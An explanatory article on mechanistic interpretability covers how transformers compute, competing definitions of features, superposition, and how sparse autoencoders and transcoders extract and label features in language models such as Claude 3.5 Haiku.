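# Features in Large Language Models and the Mapping of Their Connections

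## What is there to map inside a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. A training procedure adjusts billions of numbers until the predictions are good, and the resulting model calculates them in steps that its developers did not design and mostly do not understand. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover those steps. Some researchers in the field hold that a model computes with "features", internal units that each respond to something recognisable in the text, and that tracing how features influence one another would yield something like a wiring diagram of the model. Judging that idea requires some knowledge of the transformer, the network design behind most current language models.

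### One prompt, one forward pass

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024, completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses this as the opening example in its study of the model. A single run of the network, from the text to the prediction, is called a forward pass.

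The pass begins by splitting the text into tokens, which are words, word fragments or special characters from a fixed vocabulary. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) analyzes small models with a vocabulary of about 50,000 entries. The model looks up each token in a table that has one row of numbers, called an embedding, for each vocabulary entry. At this stage, "Dallas" has the same embedding in a sentence about Texas as in one about the television series.

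From here on, every position in the prompt has its own running vector, the residual stream, which starts out as the embedding. A stack of layers then works on it (GPT-3, a large model from 2020, has 96). Each layer contains an attention block followed by an MLP block, and each block computes something from the stream and adds the result back in:

stream after attention = stream + attention output

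stream after the layer = stream after attention + MLP output

Before each block, the model also rescales the vector to a standard size, a step called normalisation. Because the blocks only add to the stream, its value at any depth is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own and all the layers exchange information through it. The vector contains hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

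The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block handles one position at a time and is made up of units called neurons. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives a neuron's activation as n = g(x · w), where x is the stream, w is the neuron's list of input weights, and g is a nonlinear function that in its simplest form turns negative numbers into zero and leaves others unchanged. The neuron then multiplies its output vector by n and adds the result to the stream. For example, if the stream is (2, 5, 1) and the input weights are (1, 0, −1), the weighted sum is 2 − 1 = 1. With an output vector of (0, 0.5, 0), the neuron raises the stream's second number from 5 to 5.5. If the stream were (1, 5, 2) instead, the sum would be −1, the activation would be zero, and the neuron would add nothing. The input weights therefore detect a pattern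 in the stream, and the output vector is what the neuron contributes when that pattern is present. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has numbers.

After the last layer, one more matrix converts the final position's vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. The program then picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again for the next one.

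Because of this adding, as Ferrando and colleagues explain, a logit is also a sum. The logit for "Austin" has one term from the embedding, one from each attention head and one from each MLP layer. The embedding term can contribute only a little here, because the last token of the prompt is "is", and its embedding, sent straight to the output, can only reflect which words tend to follow "is" in general. Whatever favours "Austin" must therefore come from the layers, and only attention can carry information about Dallas from the position of "Dallas" to the end of the prompt.

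### Where a head attends and what it copies

An attention block consists of several heads that run in parallel, each adding its output to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues showed that a head's work can be divided into two separate parts.

The QK half (for "query-key") settles which positions the head draws on. For the current position i and each position j up to and including it, the head computes a score, xᵢ · B · xⱼ, where B is a fixed matrix belonging to that head. Softmax converts the scores into shares that add up to one, and these shares make up the attention pattern. The OV half (for "output-value") settles what the head copies from those positions. It multiplies the vector at each position by a second fixed matrix, M, and adds up the results in proportion to the shares aᵢⱼ:

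head's output at position i = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ · xⱼ · M

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) illustrates the division with a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt". The QK half matches the second "Aunt" with the first, so the head attends to the word after the first "Aunt". The OV half copies "Sally" from there into the stream at the position of the second "Aunt", which raises the score of "Sally" as the next word.

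Elhage and colleagues often found a type of error in very small models that shows the two halves of a head are separate. A head that attends back to "keep" can help complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". But its QK half only relates "keep" to the current word ("in" or "at"), and its OV half only relates "keep" to the next word ("mind" or "bay"). No part of the head relates the current word to the next one, so the head also raises the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

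The split also lets a researcher run the model once, record the attention patterns, and treat them as constants while studying everything else. In a model built from attention alone, the logits then become a linear function of the tokens, which is far easier to analyse. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to full-sized language models. They acknowledge that their method accounts for the information a head moves from one position to another, but not for why the head attended where it did.

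### Weights and activations

The forward pass uses two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. The weights are the entries of the embedding table, the heads' matrices, the neurons' input and output vectors and the final output matrix. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every prompt. The model computes the activations during the pass. They are the residual stream, the neurons' values, the attention patterns and the logits. If a user replaces "Dallas" with "Oakland", the weights stay the same, but the activations change from that position onward and the answer becomes "Sacramento". The distinction matters for mapping because attention patterns are activations, so the model recomputes how strongly one position in the text feeds another for each prompt.

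Whoever runs a language model can inspect all of it. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a blogger's guide from September 2026, notes that they can see the neurons, the connections and which neurons activate on a given question. Sawant and Krejčí describe TransformerLens, a free software library that lets researchers store, remove or replace any activation during a forward pass. In one sense, then, the file of weights is already a complete and exact wiring diagram of the model.

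A person can learn almost nothing about how a language model works by reading its file of weights. Size is part of the problem, since a modern model has trillions of connections, according to Astral Codex Ten. But small models are also hard to understand. Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with one attention layer and no MLPs, where multiplying the matrices together gives tables whose entries each link one vocabulary token directly to another. Each number then has a plain meaning, but a single OV table has about 2.5 billion entries (50,000 times 50,000). The researchers compared their understanding to that of someone who knows what it means to query a large database but cannot hold its contents in their head. Even the table's entries can mislead, since a weight may be zero only because another head already does the same job.

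In deeper models, the individual numbers in the residual stream lose even that much meaning. One could rotate the whole stream, adjust every matrix that touches it to match, and get a model that behaves identically with different numbers inside. The 300th number in the stream therefore doesn't measure anything in particular. Single neurons are more likely to mean something because, as Ferrando and colleagues explain, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which rules out such free rotation. But neurons communicate through the residual stream, and Elhage and colleagues estimate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by about a hundred to one.

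### Changing an activation to see what follows

A unit can respond to a word without affecting the model's answer, so researchers test for an effect by changing the unit's activity during a forward pass. Ablation removes the activity, and steering sets it to a chosen value. After either intervention, researchers let the rest of the pass run and compare the output with the original.

There are several ways to remove a unit's activity, and they are not equivalent. Ferrando and colleagues list replacing it with zero, with its average over many other prompts, or with the value it took on one other prompt. Zero may be the least neutral of these, because it can push the model into a state that never occurs in normal use, and odd behaviour in such a state is poor evidence of the unit's ordinary role. Later parts of the network also sometimes make up for the loss, so an unchanged answer is weak evidence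 that a unit was idle.

Lindsey and colleagues experimented on the Dallas prompt by changing the model's features, which are units of internal activity that respond to some property of the text and affect what the model computes next (researchers dispute the exact definition). When they pushed the features for "Dallas" below zero, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for Texas and switched on those for California, which they had found by running the Oakland version of the prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". We would not expect changing an intermediate "Texas" step to produce the matching capital if the model had merely memorised the sentence about Dallas.

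Suppressing a unit can also have effects that its apparent meaning doesn't suggest. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes, as a preliminary finding, two features that both became active when someone asked a model for the colour of grass. Both responded to text about green and favoured green-related words in the output. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect. But when the question asked for the numerical colour code for green, suppressing that second feature changed the answer to the code for blue. A unit's effect therefore depends on the prompt and on what lies downstream of the unit.

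### Find the units, then trace how they interact

Researchers developed the current approach to explaining a network through its units and their connections while studying image models. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) reported on InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. They made three claims, which they labelled speculative: that features are the fundamental units of neural networks, that weights connect features into circuits which people can study and understand, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. A circuit here is a set of units and the connections between them that together carry out some behaviour.

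Their best-studied case was a family of neurons that respond to curves, each in its own orientation. The team examined the weights linking simpler curve detectors in one layer to more refined ones in a later layer, and found that the positive weights were themselves arranged along a curve. At each point on that curve, earlier detectors whose orientation fits it excite the later neuron, and those with the opposite orientation inhibit it. The weights can therefore be read as a procedure for detecting a curve. To check this account, the researchers used it to set all the weights of such a circuit by hand, and the handmade circuit behaved much like the original. Olah and colleagues stressed that such claims can be proved wrong, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what an edit to its weights will do.

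Language models proved harder to map than the image network. Neurons in the image network took their input from the layer before, so the connection between two of them could be read directly. In a transformer, a neuron in an early layer can affect one dozens of layers later through the residual stream, and attention can carry its influence to a different word. Elhage and colleagues made progress in 2021 by leaving the MLP layers out of their models, which they called a major weakness of their work.

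Ameisen and colleagues (2025) describe their team's approach at Anthropic as two steps. They first identify features, the interpretable building blocks of the model's computation, and then describe the circuits through which those features interact to produce an output. They do not use the architecture's own components as the building blocks, because many neurons are polysemantic, responding to several seemingly unrelated things, and whole attention heads or MLP blocks play too many different roles. Their companion study compares mapping the connections between features to making wiring diagrams of brains, as neuroscientists do. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from many institutions, adds a third step, testing the description against the model and, if it fails, revising either the description or the choice of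 parts.

The laboratories that pursued this programme no longer give it the priority they once did. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues reported that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to problems that bear more directly on safety. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's team had historically focused on fully understanding models by decomposing them, but now favours work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. One reason Lindsey gives is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes it more urgent to inspect their activations directly.

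## What is a feature?

When researchers write that Claude 3.5 Haiku has a "Texas" feature, they could mean a fact about the prompt (that it concerns Texas), a pattern of numbers inside the model, or that pattern's role in producing "Austin". All three are present in the Dallas example, but when only some are present, what belongs on a map of the model depends on how "feature" is defined.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the confusion to interpretability researchers using "feature" for two things that philosophers distinguish. One is the vehicle of a representation, the internal item that carries information, and the other is its content, the outside thing the information is about. For example, "feature" can mean a pattern of activity that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge (the vehicle) or the bridge itself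 (the content). One can therefore ask which contents a language model represents without knowing whether neurons or something else carry them.

### Competing definitions

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tried several definitions and found none satisfactory. The broadest counts any function of the input as a feature. That includes too much, because "cat" and "car" seem to be features in a way that "cat plus car" does not. Restricting the word to properties that people recognise removes such blends but also rules out anything people don't yet understand. If AlphaFold, the protein-structure program, relied on a chemical pattern unknown to chemists, most researchers would still want to call it a feature.

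Elhage and colleagues had another definition in mind when they wrote their paper, in which a feature is a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with its own neuron. Under this definition, two properties can be separate features even if a small model has only one neuron for both. They acknowledged that the definition is slightly circular. It is also hard to apply, because the large network needed to settle a disputed case may not exist.

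Other definitions use the model's internal activations. The activations at a layer can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space, and a feature can be a direction in that space. The dot product of the activations with the direction measures how strongly the feature is present. A neuron is the special case where the direction runs along one axis.

The dominant current usage, according to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), is narrower. It reserves the word for the units of a learned dictionary, usually one from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rebuilds a model's activations from a few active units. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, write this decomposition as

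x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) · dᵢ

where x is the list of activations, b is a constant, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ(x) is how active that feature is. The definition is easy to apply, because anyone with the dictionary can list its features. But the list then depends on the auxiliary network as well as on the model. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description added afterwards, although finding similar features in different models inclined them towards the first view.

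*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds a causal requirement, defining a feature as a geometric structure in the activations that both predicts a concept and influences how the model's behaviour expresses it. *Causality is Key* describes a case where this requirement matters. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, can recover parts of speech from Google's BERT model with over 97% accuracy, so BERT has part-of-speech features if a feature is defined as a direction. But when researchers removed the information that such probes exploit, BERT's ability to predict words hardly changed. An ablation that leaves the output unchanged doesn't prove that the model made no use of the removed information. However, the causal definition requires that BERT use this information, and nobody has shown that it does.

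A feature that passes the causal test may be only one of several ways the model represents a concept. Barez and colleagues give refusal as an example. Researchers have found a direction that pushes a model towards or away from refusing a request, but the model may also represent refusal in other layers and in other forms.

Some recent papers call dictionary units "latents", meaning vectors in the latent space of a model's internal variables. Ameisen and colleagues prefer "feature", which recalls the "feature detectors" of neuroscience and the "feature learning" of machine learning, because it better conveys the unit's causal role in the computation. They extract their units with transcoders, sparse networks that imitate what an MLP layer does from its input to its output. Much like a neuron, a transcoder unit reads from the residual stream, becomes active or stays off, and writes a result.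 They consider "feature" a better name for such a unit than for the output vectors of a sparse autoencoder, which reconstruct existing activity.

Williams and colleagues doubt that the field needs to find a single correct way to divide up a network. Biologists study ecosystems, organs and molecules without asking which is the real level of life, and interpretability researchers could likewise judge a set of units by how well it supports prediction and intervention. If so, one model could have several correct wiring diagrams, each using different units for a different purpose.

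### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

A single neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of input. This makes neurons hard to use as the units of analysis, though they would be the most convenient choice because they are already part of the architecture. Bricken and colleagues studied a transformer small enough to examine closely, with one layer and 512 MLP neurons. One of its neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (messages from a web browser to a server) and Korean text. The image network InceptionV1 has a neuron that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

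Barez and colleagues call such a neuron polysemantic only if it responds strongly to at least two distinct concepts and changing its activity affects the model's behaviour with respect to each. Whether concepts are unrelated is partly a human judgement, though, because a neuron that seems to mix several could be responding to one property for which people have no word.

Polysemantic neurons make a wiring diagram hard to interpret in two ways. If the neuron from Bricken and colleagues' model is active, a researcher can't tell whether the text contains a citation or a line of Korean. A strong connection from that neuron to a later one is also ambiguous, because it may matter for citations but be incidental for the neuron's other inputs. Elhage and colleagues found that some neurons in the models they studied correspond to a single recognisable feature, but that this seems to be rare in large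 language models.

### Features as directions

The linear representation hypothesis holds that a network represents features as directions in activation space rather than as individual neurons. A list of activations would then be a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. Adding a direction to the activations should strengthen its feature, and subtracting the direction should weaken it.

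Much of the idea's early appeal came from word embeddings. In 2013 researchers found that taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen", as if gender were a direction. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) caution in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that such results depend heavily on the test. GloVe, a set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in one collection but under 30% in a larger one.

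Elhage and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason to expect features to lie along directions. A neuron starts by computing a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick out such a feature in a single step. If an earlier layer stored the feature in some other format, the network would need several steps to recover it.

Some papers state the hypothesis more strongly than others. Lewis Smith's 2024 essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* distinguishes a strong version, in which all features are directions, from a weak version, in which some are. Smith treats whether people can interpret the directions as a separate question. A model could use directions that no one can interpret, or it could represent intelligible features in a form more complicated than a direction.

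Lee and colleagues regard the strong version as refuted, since researchers have found exceptions such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The weak version cannot be refuted, because whenever a feature turns out not to be a direction, a defender can reply that the claim did not cover that feature. Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to specify the model, the place in the model, the feature and the texts used for testing each claim. They also want researchers to say whether the model uses the feature or whether it can only be read from the activations.

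Researchers have studied a small language model trained on the moves of Othello, a board game played with black and white stones. When they used linear probes to read from its activations whether a square held a black or a white stone, accuracy was only 62–75%. When they used probes on the same activations to read whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy reached 99%. Anyone who had tested only for colour might have concluded that the model does not represent the board linearly.

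### More features than dimensions

A space with 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, but far more people, places, grammatical forms and topics could help predict the next word. The superposition hypothesis is that models store more features than they have dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions. Two mathematical facts make this plausible. The number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and a long list of numbers that are mostly zero can often be recovered from a much shorter list.

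Elhage and colleagues showed in 2022 that a small network can learn to do this by itself. They generated artificial data in which each feature was zero with some fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network had to squeeze the list of features, x, into a shorter list, h, and then reconstruct it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction the network assigns to one feature. Wᵀ is used to read the features back by dot product, b is a set of learned offsets, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training penalised errors on each feature in proportion to the importance the researchers had given it.

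With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network stored depended on how often they were zero. When they were never zero, it gave the two most important features a dimension each and dropped the other three. When they were zero 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the network never stored more features than it had dimensions.

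In the pentagon, five directions of length 1 are spaced 72 degrees apart. The dot product of two neighbouring directions is 0.31, and that of two directions 144 degrees apart is −0.81. To read a feature, we compute the dot product of h with the feature's direction, subtract 0.31, and set any negative result to zero.

| Feature's direction | Dot product, only 0° active | Reading | Dot product, 0° and 144° active | Reading |
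|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 72° | 0.31 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| 144° | −0.81 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 216° | −0.81 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 288° | 0.31 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |

When only one feature is active, the readout works. The active feature reads 0.69, a little low because of the subtraction, and the other four read zero. The subtraction removes the small overlap with the neighbours, and the ReLU removes the large negative overlap with the two directions on the far side.

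When two features 144 degrees apart are active, the readout misses both. Each reduces the other's dot product by 0.81, leaving too little to survive the subtraction. The absent feature between them gains 0.31 from each and reads 0.31 after the subtraction. A later layer would therefore receive a signal only for something that isn't in the text. When two neighbouring features are active, both read about 1.00 and the readout detects no others, but only five of the ten possible pairs are neighbours.

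Superposition therefore works only if features are rarely active together. If each of the five is active on one input in ten, independently of the others, two or more are active together on about 8% of inputs. If each is active on one input in a hundred, that happens on about 0.1% of inputs. The network benefits from storing extra features but is harmed by interference, the unwanted overlap between them. As features become rarer, the harm shrinks faster than the benefit.

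Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, worked out how this trade-off scales in larger spaces. Suppose a model has m features, with at most k of them active at once, and a later layer must be able to read each one by a dot product with a small error. The number of dimensions needed then grows roughly as k² times the logarithm of m. Increasing m from a thousand to a million only about doubles this number, whereas doubling k roughly quadruples it. Adding an offset and a ReLU, like those in the pentagon, doesn't reduce this number much. More elaborate decoding methods would need far fewer dimensions, but a single neuron cannot perform them.

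These results show that superposition is possible and that training can produce it in a small network with artificial data, but not that language models rely on it. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

If a model stores more features than it has neurons, some neurons must help represent several features. Superposition therefore implies polysemantic neurons. Finding polysemantic neurons doesn't prove that a model uses superposition, however, because neurons can become polysemantic in other ways.

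One reason a neuron can respond to several features is that the features lie at an angle to the neurons. Garg and colleagues describe a model with features for "cat" and "happy" whose directions overlap. Suppose, for illustration, that there are two neurons, and that "cat" sets them to (1, 0.5) while "happy" sets them to (0.5, 1). Both neurons respond to both features, but two features fit into two dimensions, and a later layer can separate them perfectly. A readout with weights (4/3, −2/3) gives exactly 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", and swapping the weights does the reverse.

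While trying to train models without superposition, Bricken and colleagues found another way that neurons come to respond to mixtures of things. This happened even when they allowed only one neuron to be active at a time, which leaves no room for overlapping directions. Their explanation uses a model with a single neuron that is either on or off. The text always contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each is followed by a different token. The model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the right token, so lower is better.

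If the neuron switches on only for A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise has to guess among three tokens, so its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron switches on for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training will therefore favour the polysemantic neuron. This neuron merges A and B, so no later layer could distinguish them. In superposition, by contrast, the model would store A and B as separate features.

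Barez and colleagues also cite a 2024 result by Lecomte and colleagues that polysemantic neurons can form even when there are enough neurons for every feature. They still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. The best evidence for it is that learned dictionaries have yielded millions of features, many of them much easier to interpret than neurons, and that changing some of these features alters what the model writes. But dictionary learning can produce interpretable features even without superposition, so this evidence is not conclusive either.

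### Input features, output features and those in between

Ameisen and colleagues distinguish features by how close they are to the model's input or output. Input features respond to a particular token or a group of similar tokens, and are common in early layers. Output features make a particular token or group of tokens more likely to come next, and are common in late layers. Given the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", an 18-layer model continued with "DAG". Three input features were active on the word "Digital", each responding to it in different contexts or capitalisations. A feature closer to the output, which the researchers labelled "say DAG", raised the score of the token "DAG".

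Output features fit badly with the idea that a feature is a recognisable property of the input. The letters "DAG" never appear together in the prompt, and researchers identify the feature by the token it promotes. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues had already listed "action" neurons that help produce certain words among the things they wanted "feature" to cover.

The features in the middle layers are more abstract and harder to label. To interpret one, Ameisen and colleagues looked at the texts in which it is active, the tokens it directly promotes or suppresses, and the other features it connects to. Looking only at the texts can be misleading. For example, the two features for green had different effects.

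Some of these features are themselves polysemantic. To explain how the model completes a sentence about the sport Michael Jordan plays, Ameisen and colleagues grouped together several features that respond to his name. One of them responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to "Michael Jordan". They kept it in the group because only its response to the name mattered for that prompt.

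## How are features extracted from a trained model, and are they stable?

Researchers extract features from a language model by training a second, simpler network. They run the language model on a large amount of text without changing it, store its activations, and train the second network to reproduce some of them with only a few of its own units active at a time. The second network's units are the dictionary features. Depending on the design, the second network reproduces the activations at one place in the model, the output of one MLP layer, or the outputs of many MLP layers.

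### Rebuilding activations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) consists of an encoder, which turns a list of activations x into feature activities f, and a decoder, which turns those back into an approximation x̂. Bricken and colleagues used equations of this form:

f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Df + b

Each row of the encoder matrix E is a pattern for one feature, which is compared with the activations. The ReLU keeps the feature at zero unless the match is strong enough, given the offset c. The second equation adds the constant b to the weighted sum of feature directions introduced earlier. These directions are the columns of the decoder matrix D.

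Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to lower a loss with two parts:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term is the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones, so it penalises lost information. The second is the total activity of the features, so it penalises using many at once. Researchers choose λ, which sets how much accuracy to give up for sparsity. Without the second term, a large dictionary could reproduce the activations in countless ways, and nothing would favour directions that people can interpret. Researchers also fix the length of every direction at 1. Otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking all the activities and lengthening the directions to compensate.

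Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion activation samples from the 512 neurons in their small model. They chose a fairly weak method because stronger algorithms might recover features that the model's own layers could not extract, and so could not use. They also looked for a single measure of whether an SAE had worked, but found none satisfactory. A low loss shows that a few features are enough to rebuild the activations, but not that the model computes with those features.

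The sparsity penalty also lowers the activations of features that should be strongly active. Later designs avoid this. A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the k most active features for each token. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature, sets values below it to zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

### Imitating an MLP layer

A transcoder has nearly the same equations but a different target. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, take the input x of an MLP layer and compute

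z = ReLU(Ex + c)

TC(x) = Dz + b

loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The first term of the loss now measures how far the transcoder's output is from the real MLP layer's output for the same input. The second term again penalises activity.

Researchers who study circuits prefer transcoders because SAE features are hard to connect across an MLP layer. Each SAE feature is usually a blend of many neurons. To trace how a feature before the layer affects one after it, a researcher has to go through all those neurons, and which of them are active depends on the rest of the prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a feature for Polish surnames that activates a later feature on one prompt. From that result, a researcher can't tell whether English surnames would do the same, or whether Polish surnames always have this effect. Transcoder features replace the neurons, so part of the connection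 between two of them is a fixed number that researchers can calculate from the weights without a prompt.

Transcoder features seem to be at least as easy to interpret as SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues mixed 50 features from a transcoder with 50 from an SAE and judged them without knowing which were which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features, a difference small enough to be due to chance. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) compared the two with automated scoring on several models, and transcoders generally scored higher at the same reconstruction error.

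Neither comparison shows whether the features match units that the model uses. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) tested this on a model whose units they knew in advance. They trained a five-layer language model on children's stories and allowed only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to be active at a time, which made the neurons easy to interpret. They then trained an SAE and a transcoder on one layer, each with 8,192 features and eight active at a time, and found the learned direction closest to each neuron's output vector. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE.

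The transcoder clearly did better. But 0.709 is the cosine of about 45 degrees, so even its features often differed noticeably from the true ones. The researchers had also given it the right number of features and the right sparsity, which nobody knows for an ordinary language model.

### Features that write to several layers

Transcoders trained separately on each layer often find the same thing again and again. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path seven steps long that consisted entirely of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can replace such a chain with features in a single early layer, because each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For layer ℓ, with residual stream x(ℓ) and real MLP output y(ℓ), the equations are

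a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

The matrix D(1→ℓ) holds what the features of layer 1 contribute to layer ℓ, and so on. A feature can therefore write something different to each layer. The loss again has two parts, added up over all layers:

loss = Σ ‖y(ℓ) − ŷ(ℓ)‖² + λ Σ tanh(k · ‖dᵢ‖ · aᵢ)

The first part compares the rebuilt output of every MLP layer with the real one. The second is a sum over all features, where aᵢ is a feature's activity, ‖dᵢ‖ is the length of its output vectors joined into one, and k is a constant. The function tanh rises for small values and then levels off at 1. Strengthening a feature that is already strongly active therefore adds almost nothing to the penalty, which approximates a count of the active features.

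The team's largest CLT for its 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. Its normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%, where zero would be a perfect copy. The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active per token, but its error was higher, at 21.7%.

A harder test replaces all the MLP layers with the CLT and runs the resulting replacement model, so that errors in one layer carry over into the next. With the 10-million-feature CLT, the replacement model picked the same most likely next token as the original 18-layer model in 50% of cases. The team left out easy cases by using only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. To study a single prompt, they add back the activity that the CLT fails to reproduce, in the form of error nodes.

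Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) take a lot of computing resources to train because every feature needs a separate output vector for each layer it writes to. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained a CLT with 65,536 features in each of 16 layers for Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta. Training took 17 hours on eight high-end graphics processors, and the compressed activations filled about 4 terabytes.

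Draye and colleagues released their training code, whereas Anthropic keeps its own private. Researchers who don't want to train a dictionary can download one, for example from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection, which covers its open Gemma models. The website Neuronpedia lets people browse features and graphs. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) evaluates 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. It also examines open cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B.

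### Labels and their errors

The features in a trained dictionary come without descriptions. Researchers can read example texts by hand for only a few features, so for thousands or millions they give the texts to a language model and have it write the descriptions. They then score each description, again using a language model. In one method, "detection", the model uses only the description to predict which passages activate the feature. In another, "fuzzing", certain tokens in the passages are marked, and the model judges which markings are correct.

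Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels but generally found human ones more reliable. Human labels can be wrong too. In arithmetic, the researchers could check each feature of Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and they found that they had misread several from the example texts alone. One feature responded when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9, but it had seemed to stand for any sum ending in 5, because the answers in its example texts always did. The difference matters for a map of the model because one label describes an answer and the other a step towards it. Outside arithmetic there is rarely a complete list of cases to check, and the researchers expected worse confusion among the dozens of features for slightly different kinds of refusal.

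A label can also describe its feature accurately without revealing anything the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the Pythia models, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. The copies had learned nothing, yet for the larger models, the fuzzing scores of their features were close to those of features from the trained models. As a control, they gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared, and the scores fell to about chance.

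The interpretable features in random networks may come from the input words. A random network still receives the same embedding whenever it reads the same word, so its activations carry information about which word it has just read. An SAE can find features that respond to particular words, and a language model can easily describe them. Heap and colleagues found that the random networks' features tended to respond to one token or a few, at every depth. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features. The experiment shows that a high average label score is weak evidence that an SAE has found something real in a trained model, but it doesn't show that SAEs find nothing real there. Heap and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely run the same test on a random network.

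### Features that split and features with holes

Researchers choose how many features a dictionary has, and different choices produce different features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, cite an example of this effect, called feature splitting, from Bricken and colleagues' small model. One SAE had a single feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. A larger SAE had three instead, for letters, for digits and for encoded text.

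Splitting can be harmless. If a dictionary has separate features for words starting with a capital "L" and a lowercase "l", a researcher can treat them as a pair. Splitting is harder to manage when there are many pieces. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but found none. Each "say during" feature covered only some of the prompts, and the features seemed to get narrower as the CLT got larger. The team grouped related features by hand into supernodes, which takes a lot of work and makes it hard to tell whether two prompts share a mechanism.

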